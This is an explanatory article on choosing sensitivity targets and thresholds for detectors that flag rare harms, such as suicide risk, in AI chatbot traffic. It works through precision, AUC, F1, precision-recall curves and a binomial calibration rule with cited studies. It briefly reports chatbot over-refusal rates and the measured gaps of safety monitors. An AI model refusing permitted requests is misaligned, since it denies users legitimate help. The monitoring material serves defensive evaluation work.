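# Sensitivity targets and thresholds for detectors of rare AI harms

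## What does the threshold of a rare-harm detector decide?

Companies that run AI chatbots search their traffic for the few conversations that may involve something dangerous, such as a user planning suicide or seeking help with a weapon. People cannot read millions of messages, so software screens them first. This software, called a detector, gives each item a score for a particular harmful event. An item can be a message, a whole conversation, one of the chatbot's answers, or a written report of an incident that has already happened. The detector can be a classifier (usually a small model trained on labelled examples), a language model that judges each item under written instructions, or a probe, which computes its score from the chatbot's internal activations instead of the text.

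A detector flags every item that scores at or above a chosen threshold and lets the rest through. The scores of real cases and harmless items nearly always overlap, so the detector will miss some people in danger and flag some ordinary conversations, and the threshold determines how many of each.

An operator may want to find users at risk of suicide, and NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) illustrates why. Sophie Rottenberg, 29, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents and best friend had not known how ill she was, and her therapist had not known she was suicidal. Months later, the friend opened Sophie's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT about it. In a case like hers, the chat log may be the only sign of the danger, and if a detector misses it, there may be nobody else to notice.

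### What a flag sets off

How serious a miss or a false alarm is depends on what happens after a flag, and operators use flags for at least four purposes.

If a flag blocks an answer, a false alarm means refusing someone with a legitimate question, such as a researcher who works on suicide prevention. Developers also train chatbots to refuse some requests without a separate detector, and these chatbots can likewise miss real risks or refuse benign requests. Anthropic reported in late 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of test messages that carried clear risk and refused 0.075% of benign ones. Those were single synthetic messages with no prior conversation. In longer test conversations, 86% of its responses were appropriate.

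A flag can also alert a person, sometimes the user. On Claude.ai, a suicide and self-harm classifier triggers a banner with helplines. In its protocol, Anthropic deliberately makes the trigger broad so that the banner also appears for users who ask how to help someone else in distress and for fiction that centres on suicide. Showing the banner to a novelist who doesn't need it does very little harm.

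OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user name a friend or relative for the company to notify. When automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that may be serious, ChatGPT warns the user that a notification may follow, and a small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour. If the reviewers also think it may be serious, the contact receives a short message that self-harm came up, without any of the chat. A mistaken message is much worse than a mistaken banner, so an operator could sensibly use the same scores for both but set a higher threshold for the message.

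Timing also matters for alerts. One that arrives the next day may be worth no more than a miss, so a promise to catch some share of cases means little unless it comes with a time limit. In October 2026 the non-profit Common Sense Media said that ChatGPT for Teens often alerted parents late or not at all when test accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders (The Indian Express, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*). The testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, and Mint's *Is ChatGPT safe for teens?* (2026) mentions sensitive conversations that lasted as long as an hour with no alert. OpenAI disputes the test, saying that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account and that most of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense Media replies that it had linked some accounts for long enough and still got no timely alert from any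 of them. The test used little more than a dozen accounts and its set-up is disputed, so it doesn't provide a reliable miss rate.

The other two jobs involve no immediate response to a user. An analyst can count flags to estimate how common a harm is, which requires an accurate total even if some individual flags are wrong. People who collect AI incident reports can use flags to sort the reports so that someone reads the relevant ones first.

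### Four outcomes and a formula

Whatever the job, each item ends up in one of four groups. The detector flags a real case (a true positive) or misses it (a false negative). It flags a harmless item (a false positive, or false alarm) or correctly leaves it alone (a true negative). Four quantities describe the result:

- The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all items that are real cases.
- Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the detector flags. Machine-learning papers call it recall or true-positive rate.
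- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags. Medical papers more often give specificity, which is one minus this rate.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are real cases. In medicine it goes by the name of positive predictive value.

Sensitivity and precision are easy to confuse because they have the same numerator, the number of real cases the detector flagged. Sensitivity divides it by the number of all real cases, and precision divides it by the number of all flags.

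Suppose the operator scans 10 million messages and 0.05% of them, or 5,000, come from users who show signs of suicidal thinking. Assume also that, at the chosen threshold, the detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real cases | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Harmless messages | 99,950 | 9,895,050 | 9,995,000 |
| All messages | 104,700 | 9,895,300 | 10,000,000 |

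The detector catches 4,750 cases and misses 250. It also raises 99,950 false alarms, so its precision is 4,750 out of 104,700, or about 4.5%. Roughly one in every 22 flagged messages is a real case.

The general formula follows from the same bookkeeping. The share of all items that are both real and flagged is the base rate times the sensitivity. The share that are harmless and flagged is one minus the base rate, times the false-positive rate. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

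precision = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

Bulgakov and Turchin (2026) give this formula in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* and conclude from it that precision falls towards zero as the base rate does, unless the false-positive rate is extremely small.

In the example, there are 1,999 harmless messages for every real case. For half of the flags to be real, the detector can raise only as many false alarms as it catches cases, which is 4,750 among 9,995,000 harmless messages. This is a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, some 21 times lower than the operator's original 1%. Better sensitivity would hardly help. If the detector caught all 5,000 cases and still flagged 1% of the harmless messages, precision would rise only from 4.5% to 4.8%. Precision depends almost entirely on the false-positive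 rate because there are so many harmless messages.

Accuracy, the share of all items that a detector classifies correctly, is nearly useless for judging a rare-harm detector. Bulgakov and Turchin point out that with a base rate of 1%, a program that never flags anything is 99% accurate. In the suicide example, such a program would be 99.95% accurate, while the detector that finds 95% of the cases is only 99.0% accurate.

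By the same formula, precision depends on the base rate, so a precision figure from one population does not apply to another with a different base rate. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, used a language model to find mental-health talk in public ChatGPT conversations. They checked it on 370 conversations that two people had labelled independently, and found a sensitivity of 87%, a specificity of 95% and a precision of 67%. That precision is far higher than the 4.5% in the example, even though the sensitivity and specificity are both lower, because the base rate was higher. For the three figures to be consistent, about a tenth of the sample must have been real cases. If the classifier kept the same sensitivity and specificity on messages with a base rate of 0.05%, its precision would be under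 1%.

### How rare are the cases?

The base rate in the example comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which contains the company's estimates for ChatGPT traffic.

| | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

The two suicide figures use different units and different criteria. The user figure covers people whose conversations that week contained explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. The message figure also includes implicit indicators and suicidal ideation, yet it is smaller. One conversation is enough to put a person in the user count for the week, but the same person may send dozens of other messages about work or dinner, which all go into the denominator of the message count. It would therefore be a mistake to convert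 one figure into the other, or to multiply the message figure by the number of users.

For an operator that wants to alert somebody about a person, the right threshold depends on whether error rates are measured per message or per person. If a user in no distress sends 100 messages in a week and the detector's errors are independent of each other, a false-positive rate of 1% per message gives that user a 63% chance of at least one false flag. In practice, errors are likely to cluster (the same crime writer sets off the detector repeatedly), so the true share of users affected would be lower, but it could still be far above 1%. Similarly, a user in crisis who sends ten worrying messages gives the detector ten chances to flag them. Because rates per message and per person can differ widely, the operator needs the one that matches the action it plans to take.

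OpenAI explains in a footnote that it accepts false alarms because of a trade-off between precision and recall: "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. By the same arithmetic as above, a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag about 100 healthy people for each sick person it found. The footnote does not specify how many false positives OpenAI tolerates, and OpenAI published neither the sensitivity nor the precision of its system alongside the estimates.

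This also limits how far anyone can lean on the estimates themselves, which OpenAI says may change materially as its methods mature. Counting flags is a poor way to measure a rare event. In the 10-million-message example the detector flags 1.05% of all messages, 21 times the true base rate. An analyst who knows both error rates can correct for this:

base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

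With the right inputs, the formula gives 0.05%. But if the analyst believes the false-positive rate is 0.95% when it is really 1%, the formula gives 0.10%, so an error of 0.05 percentage points doubles the estimated number of people in danger.

The choice of definition can change the measured rate even more. McBain and colleagues applied two definitions to the same 620,699 conversations. Under the narrow one, an identifiable real person had to explicitly seek help with a psychological problem, and 1,317 conversations (0.21%) qualified. The wide one included any conversation that touched on mental health, which raised the count to 30,394 (4.90%). The study measured talk about mental health, not suicide risk, so neither figure is an alternative to OpenAI's estimate. There is also some reason to doubt the wide figure, because a classifier with 95% specificity would flag about 5% of conversations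 even if none of them mentioned mental health, and the published confidence intervals cover only sampling error. However, the labels in the 370-conversation check don't exactly match either definition, so one cannot simply subtract the 5%.

OpenAI does not seem to have replaced its October 2025 estimates. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new prevalence figures. NPR was still using the 0.15% estimate in August 2026, which at 900 million users comes to about 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI's more recent figures measure how its chatbot responds to such conversations rather than how many there are. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites OpenAI's report that newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations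 about self-harm, against 86% for an earlier model.

### Moving the threshold

If the operator lowers the threshold, the detector flags everything it flagged before and some more, so neither its sensitivity nor its false-positive rate can fall. Each threshold produces one pair of these rates, called the operating point. The AUC is the usual summary of a detector's performance over all thresholds, but the detector runs at only one operating point at a time.

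Suppose the detector from the example could also run at a stricter and a looser setting. The rates in the first and third rows below are made up, but the pattern is typical of detectors whose scores for harmful and harmless cases overlap.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Missed cases | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 9,995 | 28.6% |
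| Middle | 95% | 1% | 250 | 99,950 | 4.5% |
| Low | 99% | 5% | 50 | 499,750 | 1.0% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 750 more people but adds about 90,000 false alarms, or 120 for each additional case. Lowering it another step finds 200 more people and adds nearly 400,000 false alarms, or 2,000 for each additional case. The last few percentage points of sensitivity usually add the most false alarms per case, because the remaining cases look most like ordinary conversation. Whether 2,000 false alarms are too many for one person in danger depends on what an alarm triggers, not on the scores. That many might well be acceptable if each alarm shows a banner with a phone number, but would be absurd if each one sends a message to relatives, unless someone removes the false alarms first.

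In practice, an operator can set the threshold in two ways. One is to start from a required sensitivity, say catching 95% of real cases, and take the highest threshold that achieves it on a set of labelled examples, the calibration set. The operator then has to accept the number of false alarms that results, here 99,950. The other is to start from an alarm budget, the number of flags that reviewers or users can handle, and take the lowest threshold that stays within it. The operator then has to accept the resulting number of missed cases. A team with time to read 15,000 flagged messages could use the high threshold in the table, which produces 13,995 flags, and would miss 1,000 of the 5,000 cases.

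The two rules set increasingly different thresholds as traffic grows. If the volume doubles and the mix of messages stays the same, an operator with a sensitivity target keeps its threshold, and its flags rise from 104,700 to 209,400. An operator with a fixed budget of 15,000 has to raise its threshold, and its sensitivity drops below 80% even though the detector is no worse. No threshold on this detector lets an operator reach 95% sensitivity while reading only 15,000 messages. An operator that wants both has to get a better detector or more readers, or give up one of the two demands.

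## Why do summary scores such as AUC not settle the threshold?

Developers commonly publish the AUC for comparing detectors, but the detector with the higher AUC may be far worse at the single threshold an operator will use.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all of a detector's operating points, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical. When the threshold is above every score, the detector flags nothing, so the curve starts at (0, 0). As the threshold falls, the curve moves up and to the right until it reaches (1, 1), where the detector flags everything. A good detector's curve climbs steeply at the left edge because it catches most real cases before it flags many harmless items. Flagging items at random produces a diagonal line.

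The AUC is the area under this curve, which is 0.5 for the diagonal and 1 for a perfect detector. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, with a tie counting as half. It is also the average height of the curve, or the sensitivity averaged with equal weight over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%.

Weighting all false-positive rates equally is a problem when harms are rare. In the earlier example of 10 million messages, of which 5,000 are real cases, a false-positive rate of 10% means about a million false alarms, yet 90% of the weight in the average goes to rates higher than that. A team that can read only 15,000 flagged messages cannot use a false-positive rate much above 0.1%. Rates below 0.1% take up a thousandth of the horizontal axis, so a detector's sensitivity in that range contributes at most 0.001 to its AUC.

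The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, not on their values. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC on 894 patients was 0.91. A common threshold for advanced surgery is a 10% probability of malignancy. If all the model's probabilities were divided by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91, but no patient would reach the threshold.

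### Two detectors with opposite strengths

Suppose detectors A and B each give only two scores, high and low. A gives the high score to 80% of real cases and 0.1% of harmless items. B gives it to 95% of real cases and 10% of harmless items. An operator who wants fewer flags can pick a random part of the high-scoring items, and one who wants more can add a random part of the low-scoring ones. Each ROC curve therefore consists of two straight lines, from (0, 0) to the detector's own point and from there to (1, 1). The area under such a curve is

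AUC = (1 + sensitivity − false-positive rate) / 2

with both rates taken at the detector's own point. This gives 0.8995 for A and 0.925 for B. The table applies both detectors to the 10 million messages.

| | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.925 |
| Sensitivity at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 80% | about 1% |
| Real cases caught there, out of 5,000 | 4,000 | 48 |
| False-positive rate at a sensitivity of 95% | 75% | 10% |
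| False alarms there | 7.5 million | 1 million |

To reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%, B's operator has to discard 99 of every 100 high-scoring items at random, which also discards 99% of the real cases among them. A's operator has to flag three quarters of all low-scoring items to raise sensitivity from 80% to 95%, because the last 20% of real cases are among those items and A's scores don't distinguish them from the rest.

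B has the higher AUC, but an operator with few reviewers should choose A. An operator that must catch 95% of cases should choose B if it can handle a million false alarms. Real ROC curves are smoother than these, but they can cross in the same way.

### What the alternatives repair

The most direct fix is partial AUC, which averages over only part of the curve. Over false-positive rates up to 1%, for example, A's average sensitivity is 76% and B's is about 5%. Over sensitivities of 90% or more, the mean false-positive rate is 75% for A and 32% for B. Partial AUC thus ranks the right detector first for each operator, as long as the chosen range fits the operator's constraint. It is still an average, though, and nine tenths of the range up to 1% lies above 0.1%. Van Calster and colleagues advise against it, partly because a tolerable minimum for one error rate depends on the other rate and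 on the base rate. Partial AUC is also hard to interpret. ADNEX's AUC of 0.91 becomes a partial AUC of 0.14, out of a possible 0.2, when they exclude sensitivities below 80%. And an operator who knows the constraint well enough to choose a narrow range could instead look up the one operating point that meets it.

F1 describes a single threshold. It is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which works out as

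F1 = 2 × cases caught / (2 × cases caught + false alarms + missed cases)

The F1 formula leaves out harmless items that the detector doesn't flag, so they can't inflate F1 the way they inflate accuracy. But F1 still depends on the base rate, because the base rate affects the number of false alarms. The three thresholds from the earlier example show how large this effect is.

| Threshold | F1 when 0.05% of items are real | F1 when half are real |
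| --- | --- | --- |
| High (80% sensitivity, 0.1% false-positive rate) | 0.42 | 0.888 |
| Middle (95%, 1%) | 0.09 | 0.969 |
| Low (99%, 5%) | 0.02 | 0.971 |

A developer who maximised F1 on a balanced test set would choose the low threshold, and one who did the same on live traffic would choose the high one. Neither would have decided how many missed cases are acceptable. Nikolopoulos (2025) argues in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* that this defect is general, because the threshold that maximises F1 drifts towards an extreme as events become rarer, even if the model stays the same. Van Calster and colleagues hold that a measure should give its best expected value to a model with correct probabilities, and should either be purely statistical or account properly for the consequences of errors. Of the 32 measures they reviewed, only F1 fails both criteria.

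A high published F1 can therefore mean little for deployment. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a safety layer for mental-health chatbots with a sensitivity of 88%, a specificity of 98% and an F1 of 0.93 on one benchmark. Those rates produce an F1 of 0.93 when about half of the items are real cases, but would produce an F1 of 0.04 at a base rate of 0.05%.

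The precision–recall curve plots precision against sensitivity for every threshold, and the area under it is the average precision over all sensitivities from 0 to 100%. Precision compares false alarms with the cases caught rather than with the huge number of harmless items, so the area reflects differences at low false-positive rates that barely affect the AUC. At a base rate of 0.05%, the area is 0.23 for A and 0.005 for B. This is a useful correction for the operator with few reviewers, but it is badly misleading for the operator who needs 95% sensitivity, because A raises more than seven times as many false alarms as B at that level. The area also changes with the base rate. If half the items were real cases, it would be 0.93 for A and 0.89 for B.

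### The dispute over precision–recall curves

Many researchers consider the precision–recall area a better measure than the ROC area when events are rare. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) argues this because the ROC curve gives correctly predicted non-events the same weight as correctly predicted events. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) calls the precision–recall area particularly informative for rare classes because it directly penalises false positives with high scores.

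McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim. They start by writing both areas in the same form. Take each real case in turn, set the threshold at its score, and note the false-positive rate and the share of all items that the detector would flag. Averaging over the real cases then gives:

AUC = 1 − average of (false-positive rate)

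precision–recall area = 1 − (1 − base rate) × average of (false-positive rate / share of items flagged)

The two formulas differ mainly in the division by the share flagged. This share is tiny near the top of the ranking, so a false alarm there counts for much more in the precision–recall area. Suppose a developer improves the detector so that a real case moves above the harmless item ranked just ahead of it. The AUC rises by the same amount wherever this happens, while the precision–recall area rises more if it happens near the top. Whether the top deserves this extra weight depends on how the detector is used, not on rarity alone.

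McDermott and colleagues recommend the AUC for comparing models outside a specific deployment and for uses where a miss does serious harm, such as early cancer screening. They recommend the precision–recall area where false alarms are the main concern, such as when a laboratory picks a few candidate molecules for costly experiments. They also prove that, if one group has a much lower base rate than another, the correction to the ranking that raises the precision–recall area most will lie within the group with the higher base rate. In simulations with base rates of 5% and 1%, selecting for this area sometimes made the ranking worse in the 1% group. The results on real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar base rates.

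Their search of more than 1.5 million papers found 424 that made the general claim. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

Van Calster and colleagues likewise see no grounds for calling the AUC misleading when events are rare. They think the precision–recall area is lower because it measures something else, not because the AUC overstates performance. Nikolopoulos disagrees and says that the AUC saturates near 1 as events become rarer. This doesn't follow from the AUC's definition, which doesn't involve the base rate. Still, detectors with similarly high AUCs can perform very differently at low false-positive rates.

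The mathematics supports McDermott and colleagues, but their advice for cases where misses are very harmful assumes that the operator has enough reviewers to use a low threshold. A company looking for suicidal users may have very few reviewers, so it has to set a high threshold even though its misses are very harmful. If it chose its detector by AUC, it would pick detector B and find 48 of the 5,000 cases. Neither area is a safe guide to choosing a detector in this situation.

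### What happens at high sensitivity

The RARE25 challenge tested how useful good ranking scores are at a low base rate. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes this competition, in which teams built software to find early cancerous changes in endoscopy images of the oesophagus. Its figures do not carry over to detectors of harm in conversations, but it is useful here because the organisers built the test around both a low base rate and a required sensitivity.

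Eleven teams reached the final phase. They had a public training set of 3,095 images, 158 of which showed cancerous changes. The hidden test set had 23,176 normal images and 3,232 with cancerous changes, or about 12%, which is far more than doctors see in routine checks. The organisers therefore resampled it 1,000 times, each time keeping every normal image and drawing one image with cancerous changes for every 100 normal ones. They ranked the teams by median precision at the threshold that catches 90% of the images with cancerous changes.

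The winning team had an AUC of 0.920 on the full test set. At 90% sensitivity, its precision was 32% on the full set and 3.5% at the realistic ratio. No team reached 4% at that ratio, where flagging images at random would give about 1%. A precision of 3.5% implies that the winning software flags roughly a quarter of all normal images.

The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, had the highest precision–recall area at the realistic ratio, with a median of 0.532. Its precision averaged about 53% over all sensitivities but was below 4% at the sensitivity the organisers required. The software ranked the obvious lesions very well but ranked the last subtle ones among thousands of normal images. On the full test set the winner had the highest precision–recall area, so the ranking by this score changed with the base rate. The two teams' AUCs differed by only 0.3%, while their precision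 at 90% sensitivity differed by 17%.

For AI conversations, *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) reports false-positive rates at two high sensitivities. The researchers work for Sword Health, which developed the MindGuard detectors to check each message a user sends to a mental-health chatbot for signs of self-harm or harm to others. For the test set, ten clinical psychologists played patients in conversations with a chatbot, and three others labelled each user message. The table compares MindGuard with two families of general-purpose safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and gpt-oss-safeguard. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

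| Detector | AUC | False-positive rate at 90% sensitivity | False-positive rate at 95% sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MindGuard 8B | 0.982 | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| MindGuard 4B | 0.981 | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.970 | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 0.960 | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.795 | 82.2% | 93.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.740 | 71.3% | 79.9% |

The last two rows show the reversal from the two-detector example in real detectors. The 20B model has the higher AUC but raises more false alarms at both sensitivities, although neither model would be practical to run at those settings. The better detectors rank in the same order in every column, but the AUC makes the gaps between them look small. MindGuard 8B and Llama Guard 3 8B differ by only 0.012 in AUC, yet Llama Guard raises more than twice as many false alarms at 90% sensitivity.

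These figures are rather uncertain. The test set has 1,134 user messages, of which 3.7%, or about 42, are unsafe. Catching 90% of them means catching 38 and catching 95% means catching 40, so the two operating points differ by only two messages. A detector that catches 40 of the 42 could plausibly have a true sensitivity anywhere from 84% to 99%, and even this range is too narrow because the 42 messages come from only about 17 conversations. The labels are also uncertain. The three psychologists all agreed on 94.4% of messages, but most messages were plainly safe, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.57.

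Farinhas and colleagues leave out precision because it depends on the threshold, but fixing the sensitivity also fixes the threshold, and precision can then be calculated from the base rate. For MindGuard 8B at 95% sensitivity, precision is about 40% on the test set and would be about 0.9% at a base rate of 0.05%. The 0.9% figure is probably too low for a general chatbot, because the harmless messages in the test come from therapy-like conversations, and ordinary messages such as recipe requests should be easier to classify correctly as harmless.

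### Where AUC is useful

The AUC is a reasonable basis for comparison when a developer does not yet know the operating point, as when choosing between two training methods or releasing a detector for many different operators. Van Calster and colleagues consider it essential to report, but add that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

AUC has another advantage: it does not change with the base rate. It compares the scores of real cases with those of harmless items, and the number of each makes no difference on average. A developer can therefore estimate it on a test set in which real cases are much more common than in live traffic. For the same reason, AUC gives no information about precision. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, reports that a tool with an AUC of 0.70 has an approximate precision of 70% if half of the people go on to offend,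 25% if a tenth do, and 10% if 3% do.

All this assumes that the two score distributions stay the same outside the test set, but they often change. The Tokyo team in RARE25 measured an average AUC of 0.946 in its own cross-validation and 0.771 on a separate development set. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested safety classifiers that had scored nearly 1.0 on synthetic conversations. On conversations written by people, Llama Guard 3 dropped to 0.695, while Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997.

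### What to report instead

An operator with a sensitivity target needs to know the false-positive rate and the precision at that sensitivity, both with uncertainty intervals. The precision must reflect the base rate in the operator's own traffic. Jaspers and colleagues call precision at the required sensitivity, together with its uncertainty, an essential part of evaluating software for rare findings.

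*Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on 12 datasets from six countries, with specificity at 95% sensitivity as the main outcome. The best models reached 37% specificity (95% interval 31% to 44% for one of them), so they flagged about 63% of the negative X-rays. Their precision at the same point was 18% to 19%, but this figure does not correspond to any single base rate because it is an average over findings present in under 1% to over 80% of the images.

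Intervals matter most for the false-positive rate. The safety layer in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* has a specificity of 98%, with an interval of 96% to 99%. Even this narrow interval means a false-positive rate between 1% and 4%, or 100,000 to 400,000 false alarms in 10 million messages. At a base rate of 0.05%, precision could be from 1.1% to 4.2%, even if the sensitivity of 88% were exact.

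Measuring a very low false-positive rate requires many harmless examples. MindGuard's test set has about 1,092 harmless messages, so a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise about one false alarm on it. Even if a detector raised none, its true rate could be almost 0.3%, which is almost 30,000 false alarms in 10 million harmless messages.

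## How is a threshold set to reach a required sensitivity?

An operator that must catch, say, 95% of real cases starts by scoring the cases it already knows about and setting the threshold low enough to catch most of them. Because the known cases are only a sample, a threshold that catches exactly 95% of them will often catch less than 95% of future ones. The operator therefore has to set the threshold lower, and much lower if it has few known cases.

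### The procedure

1. **Define the event and the unit.** The operator writes down what counts as a real case, and whether it is counting messages, conversations or people. If the unit is a conversation, its score can be the highest score of any message in it, because one flagged message is enough to flag the conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) sets thresholds this way for detectors of AI misuse.
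2. **Collect labelled real cases that had no part in building the detector.** A detector usually scores its own training cases higher than new ones. Examples quoted in a language-model judge's instructions count as training cases too.
3. **Freeze the detector and score the cases.** Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, advise operators to collect and score a fresh calibration set after every update, since an old threshold means nothing on new scores.
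4. **Sort the scores** from lowest to highest.
5. **Choose one of the sorted scores as the threshold,** using the rule derived below.
6. **Measure the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic.** The calibration set contains only real cases, so it gives no information about false alarms.

The last step requires the operator's own traffic, because a monitor's flag rate can vary from one source of traffic to another. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), safety monitors that flagged 1% of prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of prompts from another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. In 10 million messages, that would mean 200,000 to 360,000 flags instead of 100,000. Ordinary traffic also contains a few real cases, but they hardly affect the measurement unless the threshold is so high that they make up a large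 share of the flags.

### Why the obvious threshold is too high

Suppose the operator has 100 known cases and wants a sensitivity of 95%. The obvious threshold is the sixth-lowest score, at which the detector catches 95 of the known cases and misses five.

The 100 scores divide the score range into 101 gaps, and a new case is equally likely to fall into any of them. Six of the gaps lie below the sixth-lowest score, so the detector will on average miss 6 in 101 future cases, or 5.9%, slightly more than the 5% the target allows. The miss rate can be higher still if the 100 cases happen to include few hard ones, because the sixth-lowest score is then too high. The chance that the true sensitivity is at least 95% is only about 38%.

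Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, showed the problem by simulation. They generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points each, and for each one chose a threshold that kept the more serious error to at most 5% of the relevant points. Only about half of the classifiers had a true rate of that error below 5%. Choosing the threshold by cross-validation, which averages the error over five parts of the data, did no better.

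Lawyers have the same problem when they search large collections for relevant documents. Software ranks the documents, and reviewers read down the ranking until they have found the required share of a random sample of relevant ones. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, show that reviewers who stop at exactly that point find, on average, less than the required share of all the relevant documents in the collection.

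### The binomial rule

Let *s* be the required sensitivity, and let *x* be the score below which a fraction 1 − *s* of future real cases will fall. Any threshold at or below *x* meets the target. The operator doesn't know *x*, but each calibration case has a probability of 1 − *s* of scoring below it. With *n* calibration cases, the number scoring below *x* follows a binomial distribution with *n* trials and probability 1 − *s*.

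Now put the threshold at the *k*-th lowest calibration score. This score is below *x* exactly when at least *k* of the cases are below *x*. Hence

confidence that sensitivity is at least *s* = P(Binomial(*n*, 1 − *s*) ≥ *k*)

The table applies this to 100 cases and a target of 95%.

| Threshold at | Known cases caught | Confidence that true sensitivity is at least 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sixth-lowest score | 95 | 38% |
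| Fifth-lowest | 96 | 56% |
| Fourth-lowest | 97 | 74% |
| Third-lowest | 98 | 88% |
| Second-lowest | 99 | 96% |
| Lowest | 100 | 99.4% |

To have 95% confidence that the true sensitivity is at least 95%, the operator has to set the threshold at the second-lowest score among its 100 known cases, which catches 99 of them. The confidence describes the procedure, meaning that if many operators each drew their own 100 cases and used the second-lowest score, about 96% would get a true sensitivity of at least 95%.

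The lowest score is the safest threshold that the calibration set offers, so it determines the minimum number of cases. With *k* = 1, the rule fails only if all *n* cases score above *x*, which has probability *s*ⁿ. For a confidence of *c*, the operator therefore needs

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *c*) / ln(*s*)

This comes to 59 cases for a sensitivity of 95% and 299 for a sensitivity of 99%, each at 95% confidence. An operator with fewer cases has to find more or accept a lower target or less confidence. With 30 cases, for example, setting the threshold at the lowest score supports a claim of only 90.5% sensitivity at 95% confidence.

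A detector that catches every known case may still miss future ones. In a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless records, *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) sets a "pessimistic threshold" at the lowest score among the known harmful records and describes this as a zero-miss guarantee on the observed data. For new records of the same kind, the binomial rule supports a sensitivity of at least about 97% at 95% confidence.

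### What more cases buy

With only 59 cases, the operator usually sets a lower threshold than it needs. The next table shows the threshold for a 95% target at 95% confidence and the resulting average true sensitivity.

| Known cases | Threshold at | Known cases caught | Average true sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 59 | Lowest score | 59 | 98.3% |
| 92 | Lowest | 92 | 98.9% |
| 93 | Second-lowest | 92 | 97.9% |
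| 300 | Ninth-lowest | 292 | 97.0% |
| 1,000 | 39th-lowest | 962 | 96.1% |

Exceeding the target sensitivity produces more false alarms. In the earlier example, going from 95% to 99% added nearly 400,000. The confidence in reaching 95% is about the same in every row, so the main benefit of more calibration cases is a higher threshold, which means fewer false alarms.

The exception is the range from 59 to 92 cases, where the operator cannot leave any known case below the threshold, so each extra case either lowers the threshold or leaves it unchanged. Lewis and colleagues found the same pattern in document review, where an 80% target requires at least 14 relevant documents. In 100 simulated reviews of one topic, the most expensive review based on 14 documents cost 14 times as much as the most expensive one based on 30.

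A single wrong label can also distort a threshold set at the lowest score. If one of the 59 cases is really a harmless conversation, its score may be far below the others, and the operator will flag a large part of its traffic. Lewis and colleagues raise this objection to rules that require reviewers to find every document in the sample. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) adjusts the binomial rule for wrong labels, which leads to a less extreme threshold. For an operator with a few dozen cases, it is probably simpler to have a second person check the few with the lowest scores. That person should apply the written definition of the event, so that they don't discard real cases because the detector gave them low scores.

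The rule also assumes that the operator uses the calibration set only once. If the operator tries five versions of the judge instructions on the same 59 cases and keeps the version whose lowest score is highest, the choice partly reflects luck, so the stated confidence is too high.

### High probability or on average

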